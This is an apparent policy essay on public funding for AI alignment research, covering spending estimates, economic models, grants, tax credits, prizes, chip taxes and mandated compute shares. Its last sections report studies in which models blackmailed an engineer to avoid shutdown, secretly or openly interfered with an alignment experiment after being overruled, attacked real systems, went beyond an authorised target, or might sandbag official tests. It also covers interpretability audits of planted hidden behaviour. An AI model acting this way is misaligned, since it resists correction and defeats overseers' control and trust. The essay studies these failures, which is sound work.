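*Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an essay from the company AE Studio, makes the fullest case. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method to make models less toxic and dangerous, but leading companies adopted it mainly because it made their products much better at conversation and other tasks. The essay lists ten more studies in which methods related to alignment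 improved performance, for instance by training one model to find mistakes in another's work.

The comparison with clean energy is as much an argument for a subsidy as against one. The price of solar panels fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, which the essay credits to research, government policy and growing production. AE Studio itself wants the government to fund neglected alignment research. If AE Studio is right, public money might be needed only until the methods pay for themselves.

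Customers will pay to fix the faults they notice. A bank can tell when an AI agent keeps losing its files, and can change supplier, but it can't tell whether the agent would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching. A developer therefore gains few sales by investigating that. Developing methods to control systems more capable than any now on sale also gains few sales, because no customer has such a system yet. According to the essay, even the methods it praises are highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and more capable models may find new ways around human oversight.

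Developers also have little commercial reason to run a test whose most likely effect is to delay their own product. A subsidy for making chatbots more reliable would largely pay for work that companies would do anyway. Public money would add more if it funded research on hidden misbehaviour, future systems and tests that every developer could use.

### How much developers and donors spend now

Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on AI safety research. In March 2025, Fox estimated that the world spends at most about $400 million a year on alignment. He started from another researcher's estimate of $176 million for charities, companies and universities, added $100 million for government AI safety institutes, and allowed a generous margin for error.

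Charitable giving has since grown quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists grants totaling about $550 million in 2025 and forecasts about $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 figure would come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in this field in 2025. Many of these numbers are best guesses. The amount that reaches researchers is smaller than the totals because the grants also pay for policy work and training, and some money may be counted twice when one funder passes it to another.

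Companies reveal less about their spending on safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave no figure for safety research in its draft prospectus and described the returns on it as unclear. In a separate post, Anthropic said that safety accounted for 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. Safety accounted for 12% of the computing power used for research carried out by AI systems.

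Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If 6% of that had gone to safety, it would have come to about $540 million. This is a rough upper limit, and the true figure is probably well below it because much of the bill paid for serving customers. However, the estimate excludes researchers' salaries. One week may also be unrepresentative, and the company decides for itself which work counts as safety.

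Staffing appears similarly imbalanced. In March 2026, the columnist Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Governments have spent much less than private investors on AI of any kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in AI-related US public contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

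Voluntary promises have proved a weak way to close the gap. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, as Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The pledge didn't cover computing power secured later, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

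OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the share OpenAI had promised. The pledge had no yearly schedule and no outside auditor, so nobody outside the company could hold OpenAI to it.

Some researchers have proposed much larger shares. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

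### Jones's estimate of what safety is worth

Jones asks how much of its income a society should spend to reduce a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and mitigation, which covers anything that lowers the risk. The person should keep moving money into mitigation until another dollar would bring as much benefit if spent on consumption. That condition gives the formula

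s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Here s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, so the left-hand side compares spending on mitigation with spending on everything else.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when mitigation spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum. At that value, spending 1% more would reduce a 1% risk to 0.9999%.

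Risk is the chance of extinction that remains at the chosen level of spending. Jones takes 1% over the next two decades as a reasonable benchmark. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, expressed as a multiple of one year's consumption. The usual American figure of $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023.

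Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so Jones concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. Nobody has measured the risk or the effectiveness, and in slides from July 2025 Jones gets the same 1.8% with a risk ten times smaller (0.1%) and an effectiveness ten times larger (0.1).

The fuller version of the model lets effectiveness change as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and mitigation can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

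Since most of these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, such as a risk between 0% and 2% and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Fewer than 2% fell in between, so in this model society should nearly always spend either a lot or nothing.

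The next table keeps the other baseline inputs fixed and changes only what the money can achieve.

| Share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0% | 1.00% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 50% (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0.57% |

If spending on safety research achieves very little, people are better off using the money for things they enjoy. The best budget rises as the research becomes more effective, but eventually falls because a smaller sum is enough to achieve most of the benefit. A government that learned its research was working very well might therefore be right to spend less.

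### Why the annual percentages look too high

Jones's annual spending figures add up to far more than his own estimate of what safety is worth. He calculates that people would pay about 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the avoidable risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk.

The cause appears to be that the model's estimate of the fall in risk is based on ten years of spending, but its estimate of the cost includes only one year of lost consumption. Counting the cost in all ten years makes spending look ten times less attractive.

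Under Jones's test, some spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers is more than 1: the share of avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to remove that risk, as a share of a year's GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Including the full cost lowers it to 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero. If the risk were 5% instead of 1%, the product would be 1.5 even with the full cost included, and some spending would be worthwhile.

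With the same correction, the lower bound of 1.8% of GDP becomes a total rather than an annual sum. Spread over one or two decades, it is between 0.1% and 0.2% of GDP a year, or roughly $25 billion to $50 billion for the United States. That is still many times the $1.8 billion that donors expect to give in 2026, so the case for more spending holds even though the headline figure of 15.8% does not. However, this lower bound depends entirely on the guess that effectiveness is at least 0.01.

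### A second estimate, and what counts as mitigation

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and compares several futures, from shared abundance to extinction after an AI takeover. They find that the planner would pay large amounts to reduce even a low risk of extinction. If nothing could eliminate that risk, the planner might prefer not to build AI that can replace all human labour.

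Growiec and Prettner's result depends partly on their assumption that there is a limit to how good extra wealth can make a year of life. Without that limit, the benefits of AI could be large enough to justify accepting a risk of extinction, although the planner would still spend a great deal to reduce it. They conclude that the world invests alarmingly little in AI safety and alignment research. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and including these risks would strengthen the case for spending.

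Both papers put a value on reducing the risk by any means, not just research. Securing model weights, inspecting developers and preparing for pandemics would count too, as would income lost by slowing AI down. Jones draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, nearly all of it in lost economic activity, to limit a disease that could have killed about 0.3% of the population. His percentages are therefore a poor guide to a research budget, especially since 1% of American GDP is about as much as all private investment in American AI in 2025.

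A high willingness to pay for safety also doesn't show that spending would reduce the risk, just as a patient's willingness to pay for a cure doesn't show that one exists. The open questions in Jones's July slides include how effective mitigation spending is, how much the world spends on it now, and whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

A government can still use the value of life to judge a particular programme without accepting any of the larger estimates. At $10 million a life, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3.4 quadrillion. A research programme that costs $1 billion breaks even if it reduces, by one in 3.4 million, the chance that they are all killed. That is a low bar for research on a risk that many experts put at several per cent, but nobody can yet measure a change that small. The programme's managers would have to judge it by more immediate results,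 such as whether it produces methods that developers adopt and that work in tests the researchers did not design.

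## What forms could the subsidy take, and who would pay?

A government can support safety research by giving researchers grants, cutting taxes for companies that do the work, offering prizes, running its own laboratories or handing out computing power. These instruments reach different people, since a grant suits a mathematician at a university but a tax credit helps only a company that pays tax. The money can come from taxpayers, from a tax on AI chips, or from developers themselves if the law requires them to devote a share of their budgets or computing power to safety.

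### Grants

The Alignment Project, led by UK AISI, opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries, helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. About one application in 13 succeeded. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged about £450,000.

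Much of this work has no obvious customer. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system that works in ordinary language people can follow, with one component proposing hypotheses and another checking them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives shape an AI system's behaviour, including what it should remember and forget. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get.

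British, Canadian and Australian government bodies support the fund, along with charities and several AI companies. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced that it would contribute $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's assurance that its money does not influence which projects the fund selects. That may be true of the first round, but if the fund needs the same donors again, it has a reason to avoid displeasing them.

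Continuity is a bigger problem. When the UK government published *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* in February, it promised that a second round would open in the summer. The project later announced on its website that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expected to run other academic grants. A university can't easily hire a researcher for three years by relying on a fund that may not reopen. The first projects were less than ten months old in December, which is early to judge them by their results.

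Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also supports the Alignment Project, funds a narrower range of work through its Safeguarded AI programme, launched with a budget of £59 million. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper" that would check a powerful AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model of their effects and allow only those it could prove to be within agreed limits of risk. The proof is only as reliable as the model, so the approach looks more promising for an electricity grid than for a chatbot, whose effects are harder to model.

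Applicants can game a grant by proposing work they would have done anyway and spending the money they save on something else. The UK AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 a project, has terms that make this harder. According to the institute's *Grants* page, applicants should propose research that would not happen without the money, and the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. These terms protect against people who take the money and do nothing, but no reviewer can observe what an applicant would have done without the grant. Payment in arrears is also hard on a small non-profit with little cash.

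### A global fund

Fox proposes grants on a much larger scale. He would ask 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes, including the United States, Britain, Germany, India and Japan, to contribute 1% of their government research spending to a Global Alignment Fund. He puts the countries' combined GDP at about $60 trillion and assumes that governments provide 20% of research spending. If research spending averages 3% of GDP, governments provide about $360 billion a year and the fund would receive $3.6 billion of it.

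Fox calculated in March 2025 that this contribution would raise world spending on alignment almost tenfold. Donors alone now expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, so the same contribution would come closer to tripling the funding from sources other than companies. It would still be about a hundred times as large as the first round of the Alignment Project.

The fund could pay for a shared laboratory, similar to the physics centre CERN but for AI, or countries could spend the money separately. Either way, each government would benefit from the others' research whether or not it paid, so each would be tempted to contribute late or to count existing programmes as its contribution. A treaty could limit this by making each country's payment depend on the others'. Fox also suggests offering access to frontier models to countries that have none of their own. Governments would find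 that hard to promise because private companies own the models.

### Tax credits

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its spending on safety research from its tax bill. Unlike most grants, it reaches the developers with the best models and the most computing power, and officials don't have to choose the projects.

The best-known American proposal is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It proposes a 25% tax credit that would expire after ten years. To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public safety framework.

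The rule about the previous year would have a serious flaw if Congress applied the credit only to the increase in spending. A company that raised its spending from $100 million to $140 million would earn 25% of $40 million, or $10 million. But each extra dollar would raise the base for the following year, so the company would gain 25 cents now and lose 25 cents of credit a year later. At a 10% discount rate, the later loss is worth 22.7 cents today, which leaves a net incentive of only 2.3 cents per dollar. The first American research credit, in 1981, had a moving base of this kind, which Congress replaced in 1989.

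The proposal appears to avoid this flaw. In an example in Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a company with $40 million of qualifying research gets 25% of the whole amount. The previous year's spending only determines whether the company qualifies. The company above would receive 25% of $140 million, or $35 million. Haykel also writes that the rule will stop the credit from subsidising existing research, but under this formula most of the $35 million would pay for research the company was already doing.

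It is also unclear whether Haykel means a tax exemption or a tax credit. He describes the $10 million in his example as income on which the company pays no tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that exemption is worth $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would be worth $10 million. The table compares the possible readings with a simple alternative, for a company whose spending rises from $100 million one year to $140 million the next.

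| Design | Value to the company | Lasting reward for one more dollar |
|---|---:|---|
| 25% of the increase over last year | $10 million | 2.3 cents |
| 25% of all spending, if it exceeds last year's | $35 million | 25 cents, if spending keeps rising |
| The same sum as tax-free income | $7.35 million | 5.25 cents, if spending keeps rising |
| 25% of the increase over a fixed base of $100 million | $10 million | 25 cents |

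The fixed base rewards an extra dollar of research as much as the second design does, at less than a third of the cost. If the company would have spent $130 million without any credit, taxpayers pay $3.50 for each additional dollar of research under the second design and $1 under the fixed base.

Using last year's spending as a test also creates odd incentives. A company that spends a steady $100 million a year gets nothing, but one that raises its spending by a dollar each year gets about $25 million a year. A company could alternate between $50 million and $150 million, perhaps by delaying invoices, and collect $37.5 million every second year without doing more research overall.

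The test would hardly constrain the largest developers. Anthropic's spending on computing doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, as Gan notes, or fourfold in a year. At that rate, a company could cut safety from 6% of its computing budget to 2% and still spend a third more on safety than the year before. A base that rises with the company's total research spending would close this loophole.

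The list of qualifying research is also broad. Its eight areas include data privacy, fairness and how people collaborate with AI, and companies already do much of this research to sell products. The requirement to publish would help outsiders spot weak claims, but tax officials would need technical advice to reject them. Developers that make a loss would get nothing unless, as Haykel suggests, they could claim the credit as cash or sell it to another company.

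Tax law could also penalise careless developers. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 SMU Law Review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a research credit, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to reclaim tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety programmes. Reclaiming benefits would make the subsidy depend on developers' conduct, but somebody would have to define "unsafe", so it would work best alongside an enforceable standard.

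Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, compares the research credit with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax incentive to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. He expects the same of AI developers, and thinks it would be irrational for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into making models more powerful. But it would be easier for developers to claim the credit for existing work under a new name.

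Arbel's credit for customers might take 10% off the price of AI services that pass a safety certification. It would also influence foreign developers, who would want their American customers to qualify. But on a hypothetical $50 billion of annual sales, the credit would cost $5 billion a year. It would also reward existing safety methods more than research into new ones.

Giving money to a developer can also make a race more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) models developers who compete while dividing computing power between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. One plausible reason is that the subsidy helps a runner-up catch the leader, and both then cut back on safety. A tax credit goes to every company that qualifies,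 so a government can't reserve it for the most careful one. Grants to universities and non-profits mostly avoid this risk.

### Prizes

A prize pays only for success, so the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed, and an unknown researcher can win. Funders have tried this for alignment on a small scale. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* lists a $75,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for a contest on the shutdown problem, the difficulty of designing an AI system that doesn't resist being switched off. Britain's October 2026 budget included a £15 million AI challenge prize, but it will start with healthcare.

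Competitors for a prize have to pay their own costs until somebody wins. A team that needs $2 million and has a one in ten chance of winning would break even on average only if the prize were at least $20 million, and it would need the $2 million up front. Large prizes therefore favour wealthy organisations unless the funder also gives small grants to promising entrants.

The organisers also need a target that they can check. "Make AI controllable" can't be checked, which also makes it a poor legal requirement. The organisers might do better to hide a harmful habit in some models and reward the team that identifies those models most reliably. Competitors could game this by learning how the organisers plant the habits, so the final round should use several secret methods. Even then, a winning technique might fail to detect harmful habits that arise without anyone planting them.

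Arbel suggests awarding prestige instead, through a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year. He cites an American programme that recognises safe workplaces, whose participants have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. The programme admits only workplaces with good records, so much of that difference may have existed before they joined. A medal would be cheap, however, and requiring winners to publish their methods would let other organisations use them.

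### Public laboratories and free compute

A public laboratory employs its own researchers, so nobody needs to define which spending qualifies for tax relief. It can handle secret information about weapons and keep working on a problem for years. UK AISI, for example, has more than 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the institute's annual budget as about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart.

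Britain is increasing this spending. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for UK AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the budget package's total for AI security at more than £415 million. That total includes computer security and biological defence as well as research on AI models, so not all of it is for alignment.

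A public laboratory still needs access to other people's models. In September 2026, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. UK AISI has since resumed testing the latest models, but the minister responsible acknowledged that Britain was relying on someone else's technology. More money can't remove that dependence. A laboratory that depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company, so its funding law should protect its right to publish them.

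The subsidy could also take the form of free compute, since university researchers may have good ideas but lack the chips to test them. Amazon Web Services offered the Alignment Project's grantees up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with public weights. These credits help with small experiments, but 3,000 runs of a demanding test like Zero Energy would cost about ten times that amount.

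Companies usually donate credits for their own services, which cost them less to provide than the advertised price. A donation of £5 million in credits may therefore be worth less than £5 million in cash, and researchers can't spend it on a rival's service or on salaries. Recipients may also be tempted to use the credits for ordinary product development. A public funder could reduce these problems by buying computing power from several suppliers and asking users for records of their experiments.

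### How the public sums compare

In 2026, Coefficient Giving, a private funder, awarded a grant of up to $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation that wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment. The full amount is more than four times the first round of the Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will receive $108 million, plus $52 million if its hiring and need for computing power justify it. The table converts pounds at the rate implied by OpenAI's donation.

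| Programme | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | $36 million | 60 alignment projects |
| Resolution | Up to $160 million | One alignment research organisation |
| UK AISI, additional money in October 2026 | $160 million | Testing and research |
| Fox's proposed global fund | About $3.6 billion a year | Alignment research |
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | Using AI in science |

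The Genesis Mission is the American government's programme to speed up scientific research with AI. More than 15 agencies are contributing, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that one part of the programme selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. The largest award is $60 million over three years to design and build nuclear reactors faster, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). This award exceeds the total funding in the Alignment Project's first round.

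The Genesis programme is meant to speed up science, though some of its projects may also produce methods that make AI safer. Its size shows that the United States can find billions for AI research that it considers important. The small public budgets for alignment are therefore a political choice. A shortage of good proposals doesn't explain them well, at least in Britain, where 41 shortlisted teams went unfunded.

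Charities also move faster. Resolution got its answer six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant that took 12 days. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, which a government department would struggle to justify to an auditor. The organisation says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and training in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025.

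Even with donors already giving this much, public money could make funding for safety research more stable. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) explains that the next wave of donations depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. If AI shares fell sharply, safety research could lose its funding while dangerous models remained in use. Researchers whose budgets depend on the value of Anthropic or OpenAI may also find it awkward to publish results that would reduce that value. Government funding takes longer to arrive and is best used for long commitments and for work that has to be independent of the industry.

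### Taxpayers or a tax on chips

One argument for funding the subsidy through general taxation is that everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. The cost per person would also be small, at about $3 per American for a $1 billion programme. But taxpayers would pay to reduce a risk that AI companies create for profit, and the research would compete with hospitals and schools for money each year.

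A tax on AI chips, which Jones raised as a possibility, would put more of the cost on the industry. A 1% tax would raise $1 billion for every $100 billion of chip sales. It would be fairly easy to collect because a handful of companies sell most of the advanced chips.

Who finally pays is harder to predict. Chip makers might accept lower profits or raise prices for cloud companies, which would then charge their customers more. Developers could also move new data centres to countries without the tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines such problems and concludes that a tax has to match the particular harm it is meant to address.

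A chip tax is only roughly proportional to catastrophic risk. A hospital that uses chips to read scans would pay at the same rate as a company training a dangerous model, and a developer would pay more if it bought extra chips for safety research. Lawmakers could exempt small buyers or tax only the largest training runs, but this would add paperwork and create more ways to avoid the tax.

The rate also depends on the purpose. A 1% tax could raise a useful research budget without changing what developers do. Slowing a race would require a much higher rate, which would also burden harmless uses. A low rate seems a reasonable way to fund independent research, provided that the law reserves the revenue for it. A rule aimed at frontier developers would be a more precise way to limit dangerous development than a high tax.

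### A required share of budget or compute

Lawmakers could instead require each developer to spend a share of its own resources on safety, such as the third of AI research budgets that Bengio and others proposed. A company can easily manipulate a budget by assigning managers' salaries or office rent to the safety department. Computing power is easier to measure, and safety teams often lack it.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that developers eventually use at least 25% of their compute for published safety research and 70% to serve outside customers. This would leave only 5% for making models more capable, so the proposal would slow AI development as well as support safety research.

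The percentages in this debate have different denominators, so the table puts them on one scale. It uses Gan's assumption that 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and it applies Bengio's one-third to research compute instead of money.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Safety's share of all research compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
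| Gan's starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| One third of research compute | 37% | 18% | 45% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project | 5% | 25% | 70% | 83% |

A regulator would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, because many experiments serve both. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by making companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the compute meant for safety research to improve its products would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that it had published the work, and could let it withhold details such as a model's design. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to non-profits.

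Too much openness could make the research less useful, because a developer that has to publish its code may run safety experiments on an old or simplified model to protect its secrets. The group would therefore begin with a requirement of about 5%, small enough that little would be lost if companies wasted it all on capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the disclosure rules worked. It suggests testing a share between 5% and 20% now.

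Companies could also game the customer share. A developer might hire an outside firm to produce training data with the developer's own model, count the work as serving a customer and then buy the data. It could also train its next model on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices. Since regulators would adjust the shares according to how fast models improved, a company might teach a model to do badly on official tests. Auditors could train the model on the tested tasks to see whether it had hidden abilities.

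The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers a conditional rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to shift resources to safety research or to wider use of existing models. This would cost companies less before the danger appeared. But knowledge takes time to accumulate, so research prompted by the rule might start too late.

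### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

A developer that has to use more compute for safety must take that compute from customers or from capability research. Gan models this choice for one company and a regulator. Every risk figure that follows comes from a scenario and is not a forecast.

The scenario lasts 18 months, from the point when AI can fully automate coding until it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The company's total compute doubles every six months. At the starting split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75%. Gan takes that figure from an example by the AI Futures Project.

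Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger in the same proportion. Half of the starting rate of learning needs no special compute, because a company also learns from watching its models in use. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share. If s is that share, the rate of learning compared with the start is

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%).

Raising the share from 5% to 14.8% therefore increases the rate of learning by about 36%.

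If customers give up that compute, their share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Gan assumes that the value of their services also scales with the square root of compute, so they lose 11.5% of that value, equal to about two months of average service. New capabilities still arrive on the original dates, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

Spending more of the safety compute early works better. In Gan's best schedule at the same cost to customers, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5% by the time capabilities are halfway to the endpoint. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and the same approach lowers a starting risk of 25% to 14%. Early research reduces the risk from all later development, and it costs customers less because the company has weaker models and fewer chips at that stage.

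Taking compute from capability research slows progress. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up before each new ability arrives, but people also live with each dangerous model for longer. Customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when capability research ends.

The importance of that last delay depends on whether customers can use the freed compute. If they can use it immediately, their share jumps to 95%, so any delay does a lot of harm, and it is less harmful to take safety compute from customers during the race. If the chips are unsuitable or demand is lacking, their share stays at 45%, delay does little harm, and capability research should give up compute too. The break-even point, which Gan calls the funding threshold, is a customer share of 63.5% after development ends.

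The choice hardly changes the risk when customers lose 11.5% of their services, but it matters much more if society accepts a larger loss. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under the best schedules Gan tested.

| Services customers may lose | Customers give up all the compute | Research may be cut, and customers can use the freed chips | Research may be cut, but customers cannot use them |
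|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The answer also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. If that share is above 64%, capability research should give up some compute regardless of what customers could do with the freed chips, because a small cut would cause little delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That spending includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%. If it is above 64%, a rule that protected capability research by taking compute from customers would be a mistake.

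The fall in risk depends on the assumption that safety research works. Gan set the research's productivity so that a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. That effect has not been measured, and the figures follow the AI Futures Project's judgement about a somewhat different policy. The model also assumes that there is only one company and that the regulator can see exactly how it uses its compute. The case for starting early is more general, because it holds whenever knowledge lasts and protects against later dangers.

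Gan also tests what happens if a regulator must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. If the research doesn't also make models more capable, the best fixed rule leaves the risk within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice with full information. If it does make them more capable, the gap can reach 5.9 points when customers can use the freed chips. A regulator in that position would gain more from learning whether safety research speeds up AI development than from learning exactly how productive the research is.

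## Would subsidised research make advanced systems more controllable?

Safety research has already changed how AI models behave, but the improvements are much less certain to last as models become more capable. Gan assumes that the research works when estimating what extra safety compute could achieve. Studies from 2025 and 2026 on training, interpretability and testing provide some evidence.

### Training models to resist temptation

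In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average in tests that gave it the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

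Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%. A different set of examples, in which the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, did equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on this set also behaved better in a broader assessment, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test.

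In smaller models, the gains from similar methods persisted through later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original misbehaviour tests. But Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods perform as models grow, and say other companies may not get the same results.

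*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new failures. In one simulation, an AI agent objects to an alignment experiment, its human colleagues overrule it, and it then has a chance to interfere. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5. Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, and the researchers deliberately searched for scenarios that cause trouble. Still, training had removed the old failure without making the models reliably accept a human decision. Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real systems are further evidence of this.

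### Looking inside models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. They often test their tools with an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a secret or a hidden habit, then see whether an investigator using the tools can find it.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a language model that reads another model's internal activity and answers questions about it in plain English. It outperformed every earlier tool of its kind at uncovering information that models had been trained to hide. This is progress, but an investigator can also put questions directly to the model being studied, and newer studies compare the two approaches.

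*AuditBench* (2026) built 56 test models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that only converse with the model did best overall, though tools that look inside it helped with some targets. *Pando* (2026) found that when a model explains itself honestly, asking it works at least as well as any method that looks inside. Internal access helped only when a tool could isolate the features that drive the model's decisions, and most tools could not.

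This is discouraging, because people want to look inside a model for the cases where it won't explain itself honestly. Planted secrets may also be a poor substitute for real ones. In *AuditBench*, results from models trained in one way often did not carry over to models trained in another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether success with planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. Interpretability tools have improved since 2024, but it has not yet been shown that an investigator could use them to catch a frontier model hiding a dangerous goal.

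### Testing before release

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

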